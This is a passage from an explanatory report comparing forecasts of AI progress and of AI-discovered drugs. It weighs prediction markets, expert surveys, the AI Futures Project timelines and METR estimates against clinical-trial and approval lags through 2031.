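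Real-money markets tend to cover individual drugs. In August 2026, Kalshi users could bet on whether and when regulators would approve a weight-loss drug and a breast cancer treatment, according to Michigan Public's *Kalshi and Polymarket bets on clinical trials criticized as 'ghastly'* (2026). A bet on a named drug can be settled without deciding whether AI discovered it. But people who work on a trial may know the result before everyone else. Kalshi says it limits insider trading by verifying where users work and watching for unusual bets.

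### When AI might do the research itself

Faster discovery depends partly on how capable AI becomes, and forecasts of AI progress differ by decades. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They use the term for AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human AI researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

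Lifland and colleagues draw their main evidence from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues then extended several recent trends, most of which pointed to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. These methods share much of their evidence, which comes from a single company, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems.

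LEAP's experts expect a broader milestone much later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey on when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The definition requires AI that anyone can buy and that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

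The 2050 date assumes that the milestone happens at all. If there's an 80% chance that it does, and a 50% chance that it then comes by 2050, the overall chance by 2050 is only 40%. On the same assumption, experts gave a 25% chance by 2039, which makes about 20% overall. Combining medians this way is rough, but it shows that the panel doesn't think the milestone is more likely than not to happen by 2050.

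*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey for Anthropic, found that 91% of the company's responding staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The survey sampled 1,334 employees and 10,980 members of the public, according to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026).

### Why the forecasts can't be averaged

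| Forecast | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, 2025 | AI-discovered drugs' share of recent drugs' sales in 2030 | 5% |
| Manifold, July 2025 | FDA approval of at least one AI-generated drug by the end of 2030 | 79% chance |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can replace the best AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Affordable AI that outperforms most professionals in every non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
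| Anthropic staff, August 2026 | AI able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% of staff expect it |
| US adults, August 2026 | The same | 39% of adults expect it |

The table mixes a share of sales, a probability, dates and counts of people who agree with a statement. If 91% of employees expect a discovery, each of them could still put its chance at 60%, so the 91% isn't an estimate of how likely the discovery is.

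The two dates refer to different things. AI could replace a company's own researchers in 2027 and still be too expensive, or not good enough at some other job, to meet LEAP's definition. It could also exist inside the company for months before anyone else could buy it. Averaging 2027 and 2050 gives mid-2038, a date neither group proposed.

Some of the gap is real disagreement, though. AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks would largely meet LEAP's definition, and Lifland and colleagues think it may well arrive before 2028. LEAP's experts answered half a year before METR's estimate came out, and some might give earlier dates now.

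The forecasting site Metaculus has long asked about general AI using a definition that includes robotics but doesn't require the ability that matters most for science, which is producing new insights. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that AI could meet this definition and still be unable to help automate research.

None of the capability forecasts in the table includes the time it takes to put a discovery into use. Another LEAP question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, with explicit instructions to ignore whether people had adopted the technology. In the rapid scenario, AI researchers finish years of work in days, weeks or months and can create "bespoke cancer cures". That scenario could come true before doctors were allowed to prescribe the cures. On average, experts gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

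### If AI replaces top researchers by the end of 2027

If Lifland and colleagues are right and such AI arrives at the end of 2027, four years will remain before the end of 2031. The table applies the lag for each kind of idea to one proposed in January 2028, assuming the idea works.

| Kind of idea | Time needed | First use | Latest proposal date for use by the end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software change | 1 year | End of 2028 | End of 2030 |
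| New use for an approved drug, prescribed after Phase 2 | 2.5 years | Mid-2030 | Mid-2029 |
| New drug for a rare fatal disease, by the shortest credible path | 5 years | End of 2032 | End of 2026 |
| New drug at the average pace | 12 years | End of 2039 | End of 2019 |

The software figure is conservative, since the warehouse company FM Logistic probably needed less than a year to put its new routes into use. The last row allows 18 months for design and animal tests, then uses the averages that FRI gave its panel: 2.3 years for Phase 1, 3.6 for Phase 2, 3.3 for Phase 3, and 1.3 from there to approval. To get the average drug from design to approval in four years, AI would have to shorten trials and review from 10.5 years to 2.5, a cut of 76%. Even if design and animal tests took no time, the cut would have to be 62%.

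If such AI arrived two years later, at the end of 2029, there would still be plenty of time for software changes, but a new use for an old drug would miss the deadline by about six months. A new drug would be late with or without the delay. The two-year difference therefore matters most for ideas that take between two and four years to test and adopt, which might also include some materials and government pilots.

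The calculation could be too optimistic because the AI in this forecast replaces AI researchers, whose experiments run on computers. AI might take longer to become as good at biology, or to get access to robots and laboratories. The calculation could also be too pessimistic if very capable AI shortened the lags. Some LEAP panelists suggested that simulations could streamline trials, or that regulators could use emergency authorization as they did for COVID-19 vaccines. Either could speed up some drugs, but only if regulators accept less evidence from patients or a different kind of evidence.

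### How earlier forecasts turned out

Mathematics has moved faster than LEAP's experts expected. In 2025, the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by the end of 2027, and a 20% chance by the end of 2030. Each of these seven problems carries a $1 million prize, and mathematicians had solved only one in 25 years. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow (Live Science, September 2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November.

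One solution wouldn't prove the experts wrong, because events with a 10% chance do happen. Two solutions within three months make it much more likely that they underestimated AI. Some of their low estimates, however, reflected the prize rules, which require at least two years between publication and an award. Nobody can win the Navier–Stokes prize before September 2028, so the skeptics may have been right about the delay even if they were wrong about the mathematics.

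LEAP's forecasters may also have underestimated AI's progress on software. In spring 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best model would have an 80% success rate on tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, slightly below the forecast with more than seven months of the year left.

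The low odds on mathematics resemble earlier forecasts of AI progress. In FRI's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an average chance of only 9.7% to the advances in AI that later happened, while specialists gave 24.6%, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*. The comparison leaves out advances that didn't happen, so it favors anyone who gave high odds to everything.

Bold forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated the pace of AI progress. The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to roughly 75%. AI then advanced faster than they expected. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines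 Update* that their forecasts had barely changed. Even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance that, by November, AI would be speeding up progress as much as they now think it already is.

Optimistic forecasts for AI-designed drugs have been too early. In January 2025, the Manifold market *Will an AI-designed drug get FDA approval by the end of 2025?* showed a 30% chance, which fell to 14% by July and 9% in December. No approval came. One failure doesn't refute a 30% forecast, but no candidate at the time had a realistic route to approval within the year. Demis Hassabis of Isomorphic Labs also had to postpone his date for the company's first trials.

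If forecasters are again underestimating how quickly AI's abilities improve, good ideas will arrive sooner and in greater numbers than they expect, which helps most where people can test and adopt them quickly. Drug approvals planned for 2030 will slip if those forecasts are again too early. Faster progress in mathematics is no reason to expect GB-0895 or rentosertib sooner, because both already depend on results from patients.

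### What forecasters stand to gain

Anthropic's staff may benefit if investors and customers believe that AI will soon make great discoveries. They also know more than the public about unreleased models and seem to get more out of the current ones. Sacher and colleagues found that, among people who use AI at work, 59% of the staff and 26% of US adults said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less. The survey can't show whether the staff's forecasts reflect better information or wishful thinking.

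OpenAI has a similar interest in *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), its study of scientists who use ChatGPT. Of those surveyed, 98% expect AI to increase the rate of discovery in their field. The respondents had chosen to use ChatGPT, and the question didn't cover how much faster discovery would be or when anyone would benefit.

Lifland and colleagues don't sell AI, but they want companies to pause or slow its development, and an early date makes their case more urgent. Drug executives have reasons to promise investors a fuller pipeline, but Ray Dogum, who edits a publication on drug discovery, is "highly doubtful" that AI will cure most diseases within ten years (Dogum (2026), in *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026*).

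Working in the AI industry doesn't by itself seem to lead people to make bold forecasts. LEAP's panel includes technical staff from leading AI companies, academics and policy researchers, and Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between these groups, few of them statistically significant. The panel as a whole differed much more from the heads of the AI companies, who expected AI to match or surpass humans between 2026 and 2029.
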